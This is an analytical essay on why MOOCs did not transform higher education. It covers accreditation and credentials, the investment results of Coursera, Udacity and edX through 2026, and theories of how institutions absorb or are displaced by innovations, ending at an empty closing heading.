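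Accreditors' approval let colleges award credit that others recognised. A start-up would have had to build an institution and win that approval, whereas Georgia Tech only had to satisfy its accreditor that the online degree was equivalent to the one it already offered. Supplying Georgia Tech was therefore much quicker for Udacity than becoming a university.

Public funding also favoured accredited colleges. States pay part of the cost of public colleges, and federal grants and loans go to students at accredited institutions. A company selling courses directly had to cover its full costs from students' fees, as the unsubsidised $150 courses at San José State did, and Udacity made no profit on those. Employers distinguished less between degrees and other training. In the survey of Georgia Tech's first applicants, 63 per cent said their employer would help pay for the online degree and 59 per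 cent said it would help pay for training that led to no degree. This may be one reason the platforms sold directly to companies more successfully than to students.

Universities could also decide whom to admit and whom to keep. A MOOC that admitted everyone had a pass rate of around 5 per cent, while Georgia Tech could require a bachelor's degree for entry and a B in two early courses to continue. A platform with such requirements would no longer have been open to everyone. So the platforms kept their free courses open, increasingly as advertising, and sold their more expensive products under the names of universities that selected their students.

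Once the platforms became suppliers to universities, the universities could replace them. San José State moved its statistics videos to its own system. Georgia Tech chose Udacity for one degree and edX for the next. Feldstein knew of a prominent customer that used a MOOC platform only to attract students and taught them on other software. Universities had learned to make online courses partly at the platforms' expense.

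Low completion rates and universities' control of credentials both held MOOCs back, though the evidence does not show how much each contributed. If control of credit had been the only barrier, MOOCs should have taken off when Arizona State offered credit to outsiders, but it sold credit to about 1,750 people out of 373,000. Senate Bill 520 would probably have met the same problem. The platforms did better on their own where students did not need a degree. Google's job certificates on Coursera, for example, need neither an accreditor nor a university.

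### Did universities change slowly instead?

Levin argues that the forecasters of 2012 were wrong mainly about speed. He thinks online learning is transforming higher education gradually, and that universities themselves are making much of the change. Over the next fifty years, he expects them to add online degrees, courses for companies and courses for universities in poorer countries, and to teach people of all ages.

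Online study is far more common than in 2012, though partly because of the pandemic, and a few online universities such as Western Governors have become very large. At Georgia Tech, 15,664 of 23,210 graduate students were online in autumn 2020, by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's count. A university that absorbs a technology can therefore change how most of its graduate students study, in this case largely through forums that teaching assistants run.

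At least some degrees also became cheaper. Levin puts Georgia Tech's discount at 83 per cent. He hopes that income from online students will slow the rise of tuition on campus, but offers no evidence that this has happened anywhere.

Levin's case is strongest outside degree programs. He cites a 2016 study of 3,000 candidates for software jobs, which found that a Coursera or Udacity certificate was the best predictor of success in technical interviews, better even than a degree from a leading computer science school. People who finish such courses are probably unusually motivated, so the courses themselves may explain only part of the result. Success in interviews also doesn't show that candidates without a degree can get them.

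None of this amounts to the transformation predicted in 2012, in which somebody other than universities would teach and certify students. A fifty-year forecast that universities will offer more online courses is very likely to come true, since most of it is already happening. A riskier forecast would be that universities will give credit for courses made by other universities. At the end of 2022, 437 universities paid to use Coursera's catalogue, and 88 of them, nearly all in developing countries, gave credit for its courses. Some of the 88 added their own teachers, and others used the courses alone. India had 37 million students in 2020 and aims to double its enrolment rate by 2035. Levin expects it to need such courses because it cannot build campuses and hire staff fast enough. If the San José State philosophers' fear comes true anywhere, it will probably be in India.

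## What did investors expect, and what did they get?

Universities kept control of degrees, so investors in the MOOC companies had to make money from what was left. They expected years of fast growth followed by large profits. Users and revenue grew, but not fast enough, and the companies have not made large profits. Coursera's share price fell 92 per cent between the end of its first day of trading, in March 2021, and 30 October 2026. 2U, which bought edX later in 2021, filed for bankruptcy in 2024. Investors once valued Udacity at $1 billion, and the consulting firm Accenture bought it in 2024 for an undisclosed price.

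A valuation is a forecast on which investors can lose money. Those who value a company at $5 billion expect its future profits to be worth at least that much today. But a valuation has no date by which the forecast should come true, and it combines guesses about growth, profit and the return that investors will want. Judging its accuracy requires assessing each guess separately.

### What buyers needed from Coursera in 2021

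Coursera raised $16 million in its first venture round, in April 2012. By the end of 2020 it had raised $461.8 million, according to Class Central's *Analyzing Coursera’s IPO Filing* (2021). The last private round, in July 2020, valued the company at $2.6 billion.

Coursera went public eight months later. It sold shares at $33, the top of the planned range, and they closed the first day at $45, according to Bloomberg's *Education Firm Coursera Climbs in Debut After $519 Million IPO* (2021). The closing price valued the company at $5.86 billion, or $7.47 billion counting employees' share options and restricted stock. The lower figure was about 20 times Coursera's 2020 revenue of $294 million. At the offer price, the company was worth about $4.3 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Coursera Goes Public With IPO Shares Priced At $33* (2021), or about 15 times revenue.

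We can calculate how much growth a ratio of 20 requires. If investors want a yearly return r for five years, and the company will then be worth m times its revenue R, today's value V must satisfy V × (1 + r)^5 = m × R. In 2021 the average large American company was worth about 3 times its revenue. The next table assumes a more generous m of 5 in two rows and a very generous 10 in another.

| Yearly return wanted | Value as a multiple of revenue after five years | Revenue needed in 2025 | Growth needed per year |
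|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | $1,890 million | 45% |
| 10% | 10 | $940 million | 26% |
| 0% (money back) | 5 | $1,170 million | 32% |
| What happened: value fell 80% by the end of 2025 | 1.6 | $757 million | 21% |

These figures leave out the new shares that Coursera kept issuing, mostly to staff, which raised the growth that buyers needed still further.

Expecting growth of 45 per cent a year had some basis in 2021. Coursera's revenue had grown at that average rate since 2017, but the average included the first year of the pandemic. *What Coursera's post-pandemic future looks like* (Shen, 2021) put growth at 59 per cent in 2020, compared with about 30 per cent the year before. Buyers who wanted a 10 per cent return were therefore betting that revenue would grow for five more years at a rate averaged from two ordinary years and one pandemic year.

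Investors were wrong about both revenue and valuation. Revenue in 2025 was 40 per cent of the figure required in the first row, and by then investors were willing to pay only about a third as much for each dollar of it.

Ordinary revenue forecasts were too low at first. In William Blair's *Coursera Inc Initiation*, written when the shares stood at $44.16, Stephen Sheldon predicted revenue of $362 million in 2021 and $459 million in 2022. By September 2021 Coursera had already taken in $300 million in revenue, and Class Central's *Coursera’s 2021* (2021) expected more than $400 million for the year. In July 2022 the company forecast $509 million to $515 million for that year, well above Sheldon's number, but the shares fell by 24 per cent because analysts now expected $542 million on average (RTTNews' *Coursera Plunges As Q3 Revenue, Annual Outlook Remain Below Estimates*). The slowdown that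 ruined the valuation came later, and by 2025 growth was down to 9 per cent.

### The price in 2026

In December 2025 Coursera agreed to merge with Udemy, offering 0.8 of a Coursera share for each Udemy share. The two companies together were worth about $2.5 billion at 16 December prices, according to Goodwin's *Coursera to Combine with Udemy* (2025). The merger closed on 11 May 2026. Coursera's chief executive, Greg Hart, told Axios that the combined company could offer more rigorous training than a video or a chatbot, and credentials that employers could treat as proof of skill (*Coursera, Udemy complete merger to build AI-era skills giant*, 2026).

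Investors were not persuaded. StockStory's *Coursera’s (NYSE:COUR) Q2 CY2026* (2026) puts Coursera's market value at $1.68 billion on 29 July. The shares fell another 18 per cent the next day, which StockStory's *Why Coursera (COUR) Stock Is Down Today* (2026) attributes to a much larger operating loss and a quarterly cash outflow of $32.6 million. By 29 October the market value was $1.24 billion, half its value when the companies agreed to merge.

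| Date | Market value | Yearly revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 (private round) | $2.6 billion | $184 million (2019) | 14 |
| March 2021 (first day's close) | $5.86 billion | $294 million (2020) | 20 |
| End of 2025 | about $1.2 billion | $757 million (2025) | 1.6 |
| July 2026, with Udemy | $1.68 billion | $1.5 billion | 1.1 |
| October 2026, with Udemy | $1.24 billion | $1.5 billion | 0.8 |

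The last two rows use third-quarter 2026 revenue of $377 million multiplied by four, because Coursera's revenue includes Udemy's sales only from May. The value for the end of 2025 comes from the share price and the number of shares.

A company that never grows is worth its yearly profit divided by the return that investors want. If they want 10 per cent, a company worth 0.8 times its revenue has to earn 8 cents on each dollar of sales. Buyers in October 2026 therefore needed only a modest, lasting profit from Coursera, with no growth. In 2021, when the ratio was 20, the same calculation would have required a profit of two dollars on each dollar of sales, which is impossible, so that price depended entirely on growth.

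Coursera was not yet earning the 8 cents. It made an operating loss of 7.7 cents on each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, according to StockStory's *Coursera (NYSE:COUR) exceeds Q3 2026 expectations but stock drops on weak guidance* (2026). Its 94 per cent growth came from adding Udemy, and the two businesses together had shrunk slightly. Coursera also forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $362 million, while analysts expected $372 million. The shares fell again and were priced at $3.57 on 30 October, according to StockStory's *Why Coursera (COUR) shares are falling today* (2026).

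Coursera also held about $776 million in cash and securities and had no debt, Edgeman reports. Subtracting that from the market value on 29 October shows that investors valued the business itself at about $460 million, almost exactly what private investors had put into Coursera by the end of 2020. In the third quarter, Coursera spent just over $100 million of its cash buying back about 18 million shares, more than investors bought in the flotation, for about a fifth of what they paid.

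Management is now cutting costs. On 6 July it committed to job cuts that Coursera (2026) expected to cost $8 million to $11 million, mostly in severance, and a second round followed in November. It expects to be saving more than $150 million a year by the end of 2026. Savings that large could produce the profit that the current share price requires, even if revenue stays flat.

### Growth without profit

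In the next table, the figures for 2017 to 2020 come from Class Central's summary of the IPO filing, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from the annual results Coursera (2026) published in February.

| Year | Registered learners (millions) | Revenue ($ million) | Revenue per registered learner | Net loss ($ million) | Loss as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 30.1 | 95.6 | $3.18 | 53.3 | 56% |
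| 2018 | 37.3 | 141.8 | $3.80 | 43.6 | 31% |
| 2019 | 46.4 | 184.4 | $3.97 | 46.8 | 25% |
| 2020 | 76.6 | 293.5 | $3.83 | 66.8 | 23% |
| 2024 | 168 | 694.7 | $4.14 | 79.5 | 11% |
| 2025 | 197 | 757.5 | $3.85 | 51.0 | 7% |

Coursera's registered learners and revenue both rose more than sixfold in eight years, but it lost money in every year shown. By the end of 2025, its losses since its founding totaled $911 million. Adoption and profit need separate forecasts, because someone who correctly forecast in 2017 that the number of users would multiply would have been wrong to conclude that the shares must therefore be a good investment.

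One reason is that most users never paid for anything. By late 2020, only 3.2 million of Coursera's 77 million registered learners had. Coursera counts every account with its own email address as a registered learner, and says in its results that the figure is "not intended as a measure of active engagement". Revenue per registered learner has stayed around $4 since 2018 as Coursera has grown.

The other reason is that the low cost per student that made MOOCs attractive covers only making and delivering a course. For each dollar of revenue in 2025, Coursera spent 45 cents on the direct costs of its products, including the share owed to the universities and companies whose courses it sells, which rises with sales. It spent another 34 cents on sales and marketing, because offering free courses does not by itself bring in paying students. Software development and administration took 31 cents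 more, for a total of $1.10.

Scale slowly helped, as Coursera's loss shrank from 56 per cent of revenue to 7 per cent. By another measure, the company was already making money in 2025, when its operations generated $78.5 million in cash after investment in software and content. Most of the gap between the two measures comes from $95.1 million of pay in shares, which uses no cash but leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company. The total number of shares rose from about 130 million at the flotation to 168 million by February 2026.

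Others gained more from Coursera than its shareholders did. Its university and industry partners received $281 million between 2017 and 2020, not counting tuition for degrees. About $14.7 million of that went to Ng's company DeepLearning.AI. Learners got many free courses. Early investors who sold near the peak must have made a lot of money, but few sold in the IPO itself. Existing holders sold about 1.1 million of the 15.7 million shares, according to *Online education platform Coursera jumps 36% in NYSE debut*. New Enterprise Associates, an original backer, was still a major shareholder in December 2025.

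### From master's degrees to job certificates

In 2018 and 2019 the platforms expected to make their money from online master's degrees, and for Coursera the plan seemed sound. Finding students for an ordinary online degree is expensive, but half of Coursera's degree students were already registered with it, and recruiting a degree student cost it less than $2,000. Universities paid Coursera a fee for each student, which it did not have to share. In 2020 its income was roughly $3,300 per degree student, compared with less than $4 per registered learner. Revenue from degrees doubled in 2019 and nearly doubled again in 2020.

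Coursera's degree revenue doubled from a small base. In 2020, 11,900 students on 26 degrees supplied $29.9 million, a tenth of the company's revenue. ICEF Monitor (2021) noted that, according to Coursera's IPO documents, short courses sold to individuals were driving the company's growth, rather than degrees or corporate training. These courses accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in revenue in 2020. Growth in degree revenue slowed to 73 per cent in the first nine months of 2021, and Coursera's 2025 results do not list degrees separately.

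Employers became the main customers instead. The enterprise business, which sells to companies, governments and universities, supplied 8 per cent of revenue in 2017, 24 per cent in 2020 and 34 per cent in 2025. Analysts expected 48 per cent for 2026, mainly because Udemy was already strong in enterprise sales (Savla, 2026, *Coursera’s Udemy deal accelerates shift towards enterprise learning*). In the third quarter the share was 53 per cent.

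Coursera now emphasises job certificates for individual learners. Coursera's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the American securities regulator, lists 100 entry-level certificates from companies such as Airbus and SAS, and predicts that higher education will break down into shorter and more relevant units. Much like the forecasts of 2012, this one gives no date or measure. The report also says that Google's data analytics certificate can count for up to 12 college credits at participating institutions, so some of the job certificates' appeal still comes from universities.

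Selling to employers has not solved the old problem of customers not coming back. Coursera's net retention rate was 93 per cent at the end of 2025, so for every $100 that employers had spent a year earlier, the same employers were now spending $93. In the third quarter of 2026 the combined company had 11,897 enterprise customers, 4 per cent fewer than a year before. Like-for-like revenue from employers grew by 2 per cent, while revenue from individuals fell by 9 per cent.

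### Udacity and edX

Udacity raised about $160 million from venture investors. The largest round, $105 million in November 2015, valued it at $1 billion. At the time, it was selling its own nanodegrees directly to students. Accenture announced in March 2024 that it was buying the company but did not disclose the price, so outsiders cannot compare it with the $1 billion valuation. Udacity had by then ended up in much the same market as Coursera, and Accenture wanted it for LearnVantage, Accenture's business for training its clients' employees. Accenture planned to spend $1 billion on LearnVantage over three years.

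The sellers of edX did far better than the buyer. Harvard and MIT had each committed $30 million to it in 2012, and in June 2021, three months after Coursera's flotation, 2U agreed to buy it for $800 million in cash. The money went to a non-profit that the two universities set up. 2U hoped, as Coursera did, to recruit students for its online degrees cheaply from millions of registered learners. It borrowed heavily for the purchase, and in July 2024 it filed for bankruptcy under a plan that cut its debt by more than half and handed the company to its lenders. 2U had lost money for years before it bought edX, so the purchase was probably not the only cause, but $800 million was a very high price for access to learners who mostly had never finished a course.

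### Was it interest rates and the end of the pandemic?

Defenders of these investments can argue that nobody in 2021 foresaw how far interest rates would rise, and that the end of the pandemic hurt every education company. Higher rates lower the value of any company whose profits are expected far in the future, because investors can earn more elsewhere while they wait. The yield on ten-year American government bonds rose from about 1.7 per cent when Coursera went public to nearly 5.3 per cent in October 2026.

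The rise in interest rates is too small to explain the fall in Coursera's shares. If it lifted the return that investors want from 10 to 13.5 per cent, a profit expected in 20 years would lose 47 per cent of its present value, since (1.10/1.135)^20 is about 0.53. Coursera's shares lost 92 per cent, and buyers in 2021 were presumably hoping for profits well before 2041, which would lose less value. Coursera also benefited from higher rates, earning $32 million on its cash in 2025. Higher rates matter more for 2U, which had to pay interest on its debt.

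The pandemic explanation fits Coursera's share price better than its business. Revenue more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, with no fall when campuses reopened. On the day Coursera went public, Jeff Maggioncalda, then its chief executive, predicted that "We will not all go back to working the same way", and the share of American students who study online has stayed far above its pre-pandemic level. He was right about adoption, but shareholders still lost money. Revenue growth had slowed to less than a third of its 2019 rate.

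Comparable companies fared badly. A private funding round valued Udemy at $3 billion a few months before Coursera went public. In the merger with Coursera, Udemy's shareholders received about two-fifths of the combined company, a stake worth roughly $1 billion at December 2025 prices. Coursera's value had dropped by about three-quarters by then. Pluralsight, which sells technology courses to employers, had higher revenue than Coursera in 2020. A private equity firm bought it for about $3.5 billion in 2021, and Pluralsight's lenders took it over in 2024. Revenue at Chegg, a homework-help company, was 40 per cent lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026)).

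The whole group fell together, as the defenders would expect. But investors had backed all of these companies expecting the online learning boom of 2020 to continue, and the group would also have fallen together if that expectation was wrong. Udemy and Pluralsight did not depend on universities or degrees, so their losses suggest that control of credentials was not the only thing keeping MOOC companies from making a profit.

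Duolingo, the language-learning app, went public four months after Coursera at $102 a share and faced the same interest rates and reopening. At the end of 2024 its shares were worth more than three times that. They lost nearly half their value in 2025 but ended the year well above the offer price. Duolingo's revenue grew by more than 40 per cent in each of the three years after 2021, close to the rate buyers of Coursera's shares had needed.

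## What separates an innovation that institutions absorb from one that transforms them?

The likeliest answer is that innovations displaced established institutions when people could adopt them without the institution's permission and the innovations replaced something people were already paying for. This rule fits eight well-known cases, from school radio to newspaper advertising. MOOCs fell short of both conditions. Anyone could take a course, but only a university could turn it into credit, and students were paying universities for degrees more than for lectures. The rule deserves only moderate trust because it was drawn from cases whose outcomes were already known.

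Scholars argued over this question long before MOOCs. Larry Cuban studied why schools fit new machines into old habits, and Clayton Christensen studied why strong companies lose to weak ones. Everett Rogers asked what makes people adopt a new thing quickly, and Paul David asked why factories took decades to gain from electricity. Their answers seem to conflict partly because they were explaining different outcomes.

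### Why schools tame new machines

Between 1981 and 1991, the share of American schools with computers rose from 18 to 98 per cent, yet the pupils who used them did so for little more than an hour a week, about 4 per cent of teaching time. Cuban (1992) used these figures in *Computers Meet Classroom; Classroom Wins* to show that schools can adopt a technology widely and still use it little. His earlier book, *Teachers and Machines* (1986), traced the same hope of teaching more with less effort through film, radio and television.

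By Cuban's account, each machine went through much the same cycle. Promoters promised a revolution, as when Thomas Edison predicted in 1922 that film would largely replace textbooks within a few years (from Cuban's article, reprinted in NowComment's *Computers Meet Classroom*). Schools then bought a limited number of machines, teachers found them hard to get hold of, researchers measured small gains in learning, and reformers blamed the teachers. In Education Week (1996), Cuban put more of the blame on the reformers for making inflated claims and knowing little about classrooms.

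His explanation is that most adults believe teaching is telling, learning is listening and knowledge is what books contain. Schools also sort children by age, give each teacher a separate room and divide the day into short periods. Teachers often use machines that fit these beliefs and arrangements, and seldom use others.

This explanation risks being circular, since anyone can say afterwards that an unused machine did not fit. Cuban partly avoids the problem by naming the arrangements a machine has to fit, which an observer could check beforehand. For example, a radio lesson broadcast at ten o'clock is no use to a class that has arithmetic at ten.

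Cuban also forecast in 1992 that classrooms mixing old and new methods would slowly spread, and he rejected the gloomier view that schools would use computers to go on as before. The gloomier view was probably nearer the truth. About two decades later, when there was roughly one computer for every three pupils, Cuban concluded in *MOOCs Carve Out a Narrow Niche in Higher Education* that teachers had added software to their repertoire but that teaching had not changed in any basic way.

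Cuban predicted what would happen to MOOCs better than almost anyone else in the earlier table. He had signed up for the Stanford artificial intelligence course in 2011 and dropped out. In a 2012 post, *MOOCs and Hype Again* (National Education Policy Center), he declined to say whether MOOCs would transform universities. Later, in *Whither MOOCs?* (National Education Policy Center), he predicted that universities would tame MOOCs by fitting them into existing programmes, and that some of the main MOOC companies would be gone by 2020. The second prediction was wrong for the best-known companies, since Coursera, edX, Udacity and FutureLearn were all still running that year.

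At the end of 2013, in *Predictions about Technology in K-12 and Higher Education for 2024*, Cuban predicted that by 2024 community colleges and state universities, but not elite institutions, would have slowly worked MOOCs into degrees that earned money. Georgia Tech and Illinois, both public, did roughly this. He was wrong about community colleges, because the degrees that succeeded were master's degrees, which community colleges do not award. He was also wrong about elite institutions, because Georgia Tech's computer science department is among the most elite.

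Cuban's other argument came from economics. In work such as teaching, nursing and music, wages rise while output per worker barely does, which economists call the cost disease. For example, four musicians still need nine minutes to play a Beethoven quartet that took nine minutes in the nineteenth century. But a recording lets millions of people hear those nine minutes, and MOOC promoters hoped recorded lectures would do the same for teaching. Most students, however, need personal help that listeners don't.

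### How a weak newcomer displaces a strong incumbent

Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation concerns companies whose customers can leave, whereas pupils generally can't leave their school. *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) describes how established companies improve their products for their most demanding customers and end up offering others more than they need. A smaller company then starts with customers the leaders neglect. These may be people at the bottom of the market who will accept something cheaper and merely good enough, or people who previously bought nothing. Bowling-league organisers, for example, couldn't afford a photocopier until personal copiers appeared. The leaders see little profit in these customers and let them go. The newcomer improves its product until mainstream customers find it good enough and switch.

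By this definition, a cheap or startling new product is not necessarily disruptive. Christensen and his co-authors denied that Uber had disrupted taxis, because it began by offering a better service to people who already hired cabs. But they agreed that Uber was transforming the taxi business, and they attributed its success to the rules on entry and prices that had kept taxi companies from innovating.

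MOOCs fit the theory poorly, and people could have noticed this at the time. Many early students already had degrees, so universities had not neglected them. Universities rushed to join the platforms instead of ignoring them. Most importantly, the courses did not move towards the mainstream, since completion rates did not improve over six years. Christensen's forecasts also gave universities 10 to 15 years, although he and his colleagues wrote that complete substitution "may take decades", if it happens at all, and noted that department stores were still trading more than 50 years after the first discount store opened.

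### Testing the theory on its own examples

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory against case histories, the kind of evidence Christensen preferred. They took all 77 examples from two of his books, *The Innovator's Dilemma* and *The Innovator's Solution*, and questioned at least one expert on each. They did not mention disruption until the end, to avoid prompting the experts. The results appeared in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). The counts below are from Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015).

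| Condition | Cases that met it, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| The established companies were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| The established companies could have responded but did not do so effectively | 47 |
| They floundered, meaning that they lost substantial market share | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Experts rejected the second condition, overshooting, most often. One asked what it would mean in surgery: "too little risk of death?" Another wondered how education could be too effective. For the same reason, the condition is hard to apply to universities, unless they overshoot on things such as sports facilities that some students would rather not pay for.

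The conditions are only weakly related. If they were independent, we would expect between four and five of the 77 cases to meet all of them by chance (77 × 53/77 × 17/77 × 47/77 × 48/77). The researchers found seven. They took this as proof that disruption sometimes happens as Christensen described, with Amazon and Salesforce among the examples, but not that it happens often.

*Debating Disruptive Innovation* presents the views of Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman. Vázquez Sampere, one of the theory's defenders, objects that it has more than four elements and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries. The objection about numbers is reasonable, although the researchers resolved disagreements between experts in the theory's favour. The objection about elements weakens his case, because adding requirements could only lower the number of cases that met them all.

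A better objection is that a newcomer selling to people who previously bought nothing doesn't need established companies to have overshot anybody's needs. But even without the second condition, no more than 47 cases could meet the other three. At least 30 would fail because the established companies could not have responded. Postal services, for instance, had neither the skills nor the freedom to build an email business.

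The 77 cases also give a rough base rate. Christensen chose them as examples of disruption, so incumbents should have done worse in them than in a random set of industries, and King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, says the sample favoured the theory. Incumbents still avoided serious losses in 29 of the 77, or 38 per cent. Someone who called an industry "disrupted" in advance, knowing nothing else about it, should therefore have put the chance of serious losses for its leaders well below 100 per cent.

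Christensen replied in December 2015 that success had never been part of the definition of disruption, and that some disruptive companies fail. This is hard to reconcile with his 2003 book with Raynor, which said that disruptors were on a path that would "ultimately crush the incumbents". His reply also makes the theory harder to test, much as Horn's looser definitions of failure did for the forecast about colleges.

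In a later refinement, *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) argued that a technology is disruptive only in relation to how a particular company makes money. The internet helped catalogue retailers, who already sold at a distance, and hurt shops that could not use it to cut their costs. Online video similarly threatens a college that depends on lecture fees and helps one that sells selective admission.

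### What makes people adopt quickly

Rogers, a sociologist, was interested in speed. Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, identified five attributes that affect how fast an innovation spreads, all of them as potential users see them:

- relative advantage, or how much better it seems than what it replaces
- compatibility with users' values, experience and needs
- complexity, which slows adoption
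- trialability, or how easily people can try it on a small scale
- observability, or how visible the results are to others.

MOOCs do very well on Rogers's list of attributes if adoption means registering, since people could try a course and leave at no cost, but badly if it means earning a qualification, because certificates were incompatible with what employers and universities accepted. Rogers admitted that researchers in his field paid more attention to the decision to adopt an innovation than to what people did with it afterwards. A forecast of registrations based on his attributes would have been right, but it would have shown little about what universities would do.

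Legal Evolution, a blog about innovation in law, summarises a later edition of the book as saying that the five attributes explain between 49 and 87 per cent of the variation in how fast innovations spread. According to the summary, people can decide individually, a group can agree together, or somebody in authority can choose for everyone. Group decisions are usually the slowest and decisions by authority the fastest, though people may find ways round an order they dislike. Universities use all three. Students choose courses, professors vote on curricula, and in 2020 administrators closed classrooms.

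The figure of 49 to 87 per cent is weak evidence that the attributes can forecast adoption, because most of this research measured them after people had adopted. Rogers called it "postdiction instead of prediction". He also warned that attributes change. A pocket calculator cost about $250 in 1972 and $10 a few years later. His example of a slow innovation was home video equipment, which about 3 per cent of people had after eight years, but well over half of American homes had a video recorder by the end of the 1980s.

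### Factories that had to be rebuilt

Factories began to use electricity in the 1880s but gained little from it until the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that for about three decades the output of American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year relative to its inputs of labour and capital. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year.

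The delay came largely from the buildings. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Owners at first added electric motors to this arrangement, with each motor turning a section of shaft for a group of machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the later change to a separate motor on every machine. Factories then no longer needed the heavy shafts or the strong walls that held them up, so companies could put up light, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But few owners would demolish a factory that still worked, so the gains came only when companies built new plants. Electricity supplied just over half of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent ten years later.

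David and Wright thought reorganisation was only part of the explanation. Electricity from regional utilities had become cheaper, and the end of mass immigration had pushed real industrial wages 50 to 70 per cent above their level a decade earlier. Higher wages gave owners a reason to use labour better.

Established manufacturers absorbed electricity, since they kept control of their money, staff and products, yet it changed how nearly every industry worked. Knowing that institutions absorbed an innovation therefore shows us who stayed in charge, but little about how large the effects were. The other three theories miss this distinction.

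Cuban's evidence casts doubt on the idea that computers would bring gains if schools were rebuilt around them, instead of adding them to unreformed classrooms the way manufacturers bolted motors onto old shafts. In the 1960s and 1970s, some districts built new schools around television, language laboratories and programmed learning, but in less than ten years the machines were obsolete, broken or unused. Cuban still kept an open mind. Herold (2017) reports that after three decades of scepticism he began visiting schools that had adopted technology "whole hog".

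### Six features to check

Each of these explanations suggests questions to ask about an innovation before its outcome is clear. The MOOC record suggests two more, about credentials and effort.

- **Consent.** Can people use it without the agreement of the established institution? Rogers's three kinds of decision suggest this question.
- **Credential or licence.** Does its value depend on a degree, licence or copyright that established institutions control?
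- **Effort.** Must users work at it for weeks or months before they benefit?
- **Payment.** Does it replace what customers or taxpayers pay for, or only something that was free or incidental?
- **Improvement.** How quickly does it get better at what mainstream customers want? Christensen's theory depends on this.
- **Reorganisation.** How much would an institution have to change to benefit from it? This question comes from David and, for schools, from Cuban.

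The next table scores each innovation on the first five, with one point for each answer that favours transformation and half a point for "partly". Reorganisation is not scored because it can work in either direction. The scores for the school cases rely on Cuban's histories. All the scores are judgements, and a different scorer would change some.

| Innovation | Usable without consent? | Free of incumbents' licences? | Little effort for users? | Replaces the paid part? | Improved fast? | Score | Reorganisation needed | What happened |
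|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational radio and television | No | No | No | No | No | 0 | Some | Absorbed, little used |
| Teaching machines | No | No | No | Partly | No | 0.5 | Much | Mostly abandoned |
| MOOCs | Partly | No | No | No | No | 0.5 | Little | Absorbed |
| Learning management systems | No | No | Yes | No | No | 1 | Little | Absorbed, used almost everywhere |
| Emergency remote teaching, 2020 | No | No | No | Yes | No | 1 | Little | Nearly universal, then partly reversed |
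| Large online universities | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | 2.5 | Much | Partly transformative |
| Recorded music online | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.5 | Much | Partly transformative |
| Newspaper classified advertising online | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | Much | Transformative |

Teaching machines, which psychologists such as B. F. Skinner promoted in the 1950s, showed a pupil one small question at a time and marked the answer immediately. They get half a point for payment because promoters wanted them to do some of a teacher's work. Learning management systems are websites where teachers post readings, collect assignments and record marks. Nearly every American college has one, because administrators can buy it for everybody and professors can keep teaching as they did before.

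Online classified advertising is the clearest example of an innovation that transformed institutions. Sellers and employers could post notices on websites such as Craigslist, usually for free, and buyers could search them in seconds. They didn't need a newspaper's agreement or a licence. Classified revenue at American newspapers fell from nearly $20 billion in 2000 to under $6 billion in 2010. The recession deepened the fall by reducing job and housing advertisements, but most of the business never returned. Newspapers lost the income that had paid for much of their reporting.

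Digital technology only partly transformed the recorded music industry. It changed who sells music and how people pay, but the owners of the recordings kept their position. Listeners could copy files without permission, and American sales fell by more than half between 1999 and 2014. Record shops lost business and streaming services took over distribution. Because the big record companies owned the copyrights, legal services had to pay them. Revenue has grown since 2016, mostly from subscriptions.

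### Which features predict the outcome?

If "partly" counts as yes, each feature can be used alone to pick out the three innovations that were at least partly transformative. Consent, licences and improvement each misclassify one case, and effort and payment each misclassify two. Requiring both consent and payment misclassifies none, because MOOCs fail on payment, while teaching machines and the remote classes of 2020 fail on consent.

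This explains the disagreement between Cuban and Christensen. Schools decide which machines enter the classroom, so they can keep the ones that suit them, as Cuban describes. Newspapers could not stop advertisers from going elsewhere, as Christensen's theory requires.

Licences seem to affect how much of an existing institution survives. Record companies controlled music rights that the new services needed, while newspapers had no similar control. But a licence protects an institution reliably only when customers want the licence itself. Taxi drivers in many cities needed permits, yet Uber grew anyway because passengers wanted a ride and cared little about the permit. Universities are in a different position because employers often ask for the degree.

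An institution tends to drop a technology that would require it to change a great deal if its users can't leave, as schools dropped teaching machines. If users can leave, somebody else builds an organisation around the technology. That threatens incumbents, who must take apart a profitable business to follow. Gilbert's research on newspapers, which Christensen, McDonald and colleagues describe, found one that kept its lead online and had set up a structurally separate digital business from the start.

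### Where the pattern breaks

Remote teaching in 2020 is the worst fit. It scores 1, yet three-quarters of American students took an online course that autumn. The features describe what people choose under ordinary conditions, not what administrators order in a pandemic. The case counts as absorption because universities kept control of teaching and degrees, but no score on this list would have predicted how many students would study online.

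Learning management systems score about as low as MOOCs but spread much further. A low score means that institutions will probably stay in control, but the innovation may still be widely used. Rogers's attributes, especially compatibility, are a better guide to how widely it will spread.

Large online universities are hard to classify. Western Governors is a new provider that teaches and certifies people in an unusual way, but it is also an accredited university that awards ordinary degrees. A strict scorer could therefore say that higher education absorbed online teaching here too, in which case the rule about consent and payment would no longer hold.

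Job certificates from companies such as Google show that the same technology can score differently in different uses. They score 2.5, the same as online universities, whereas MOOCs as a substitute for a bachelor's degree score 0.5. People can take the certificates without a university's consent, and a company issues the credential. The certificates replace part of what a vocational college charges for, but students have to work for them, and they have improved slowly, if at all.

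### How far to trust a list made in hindsight

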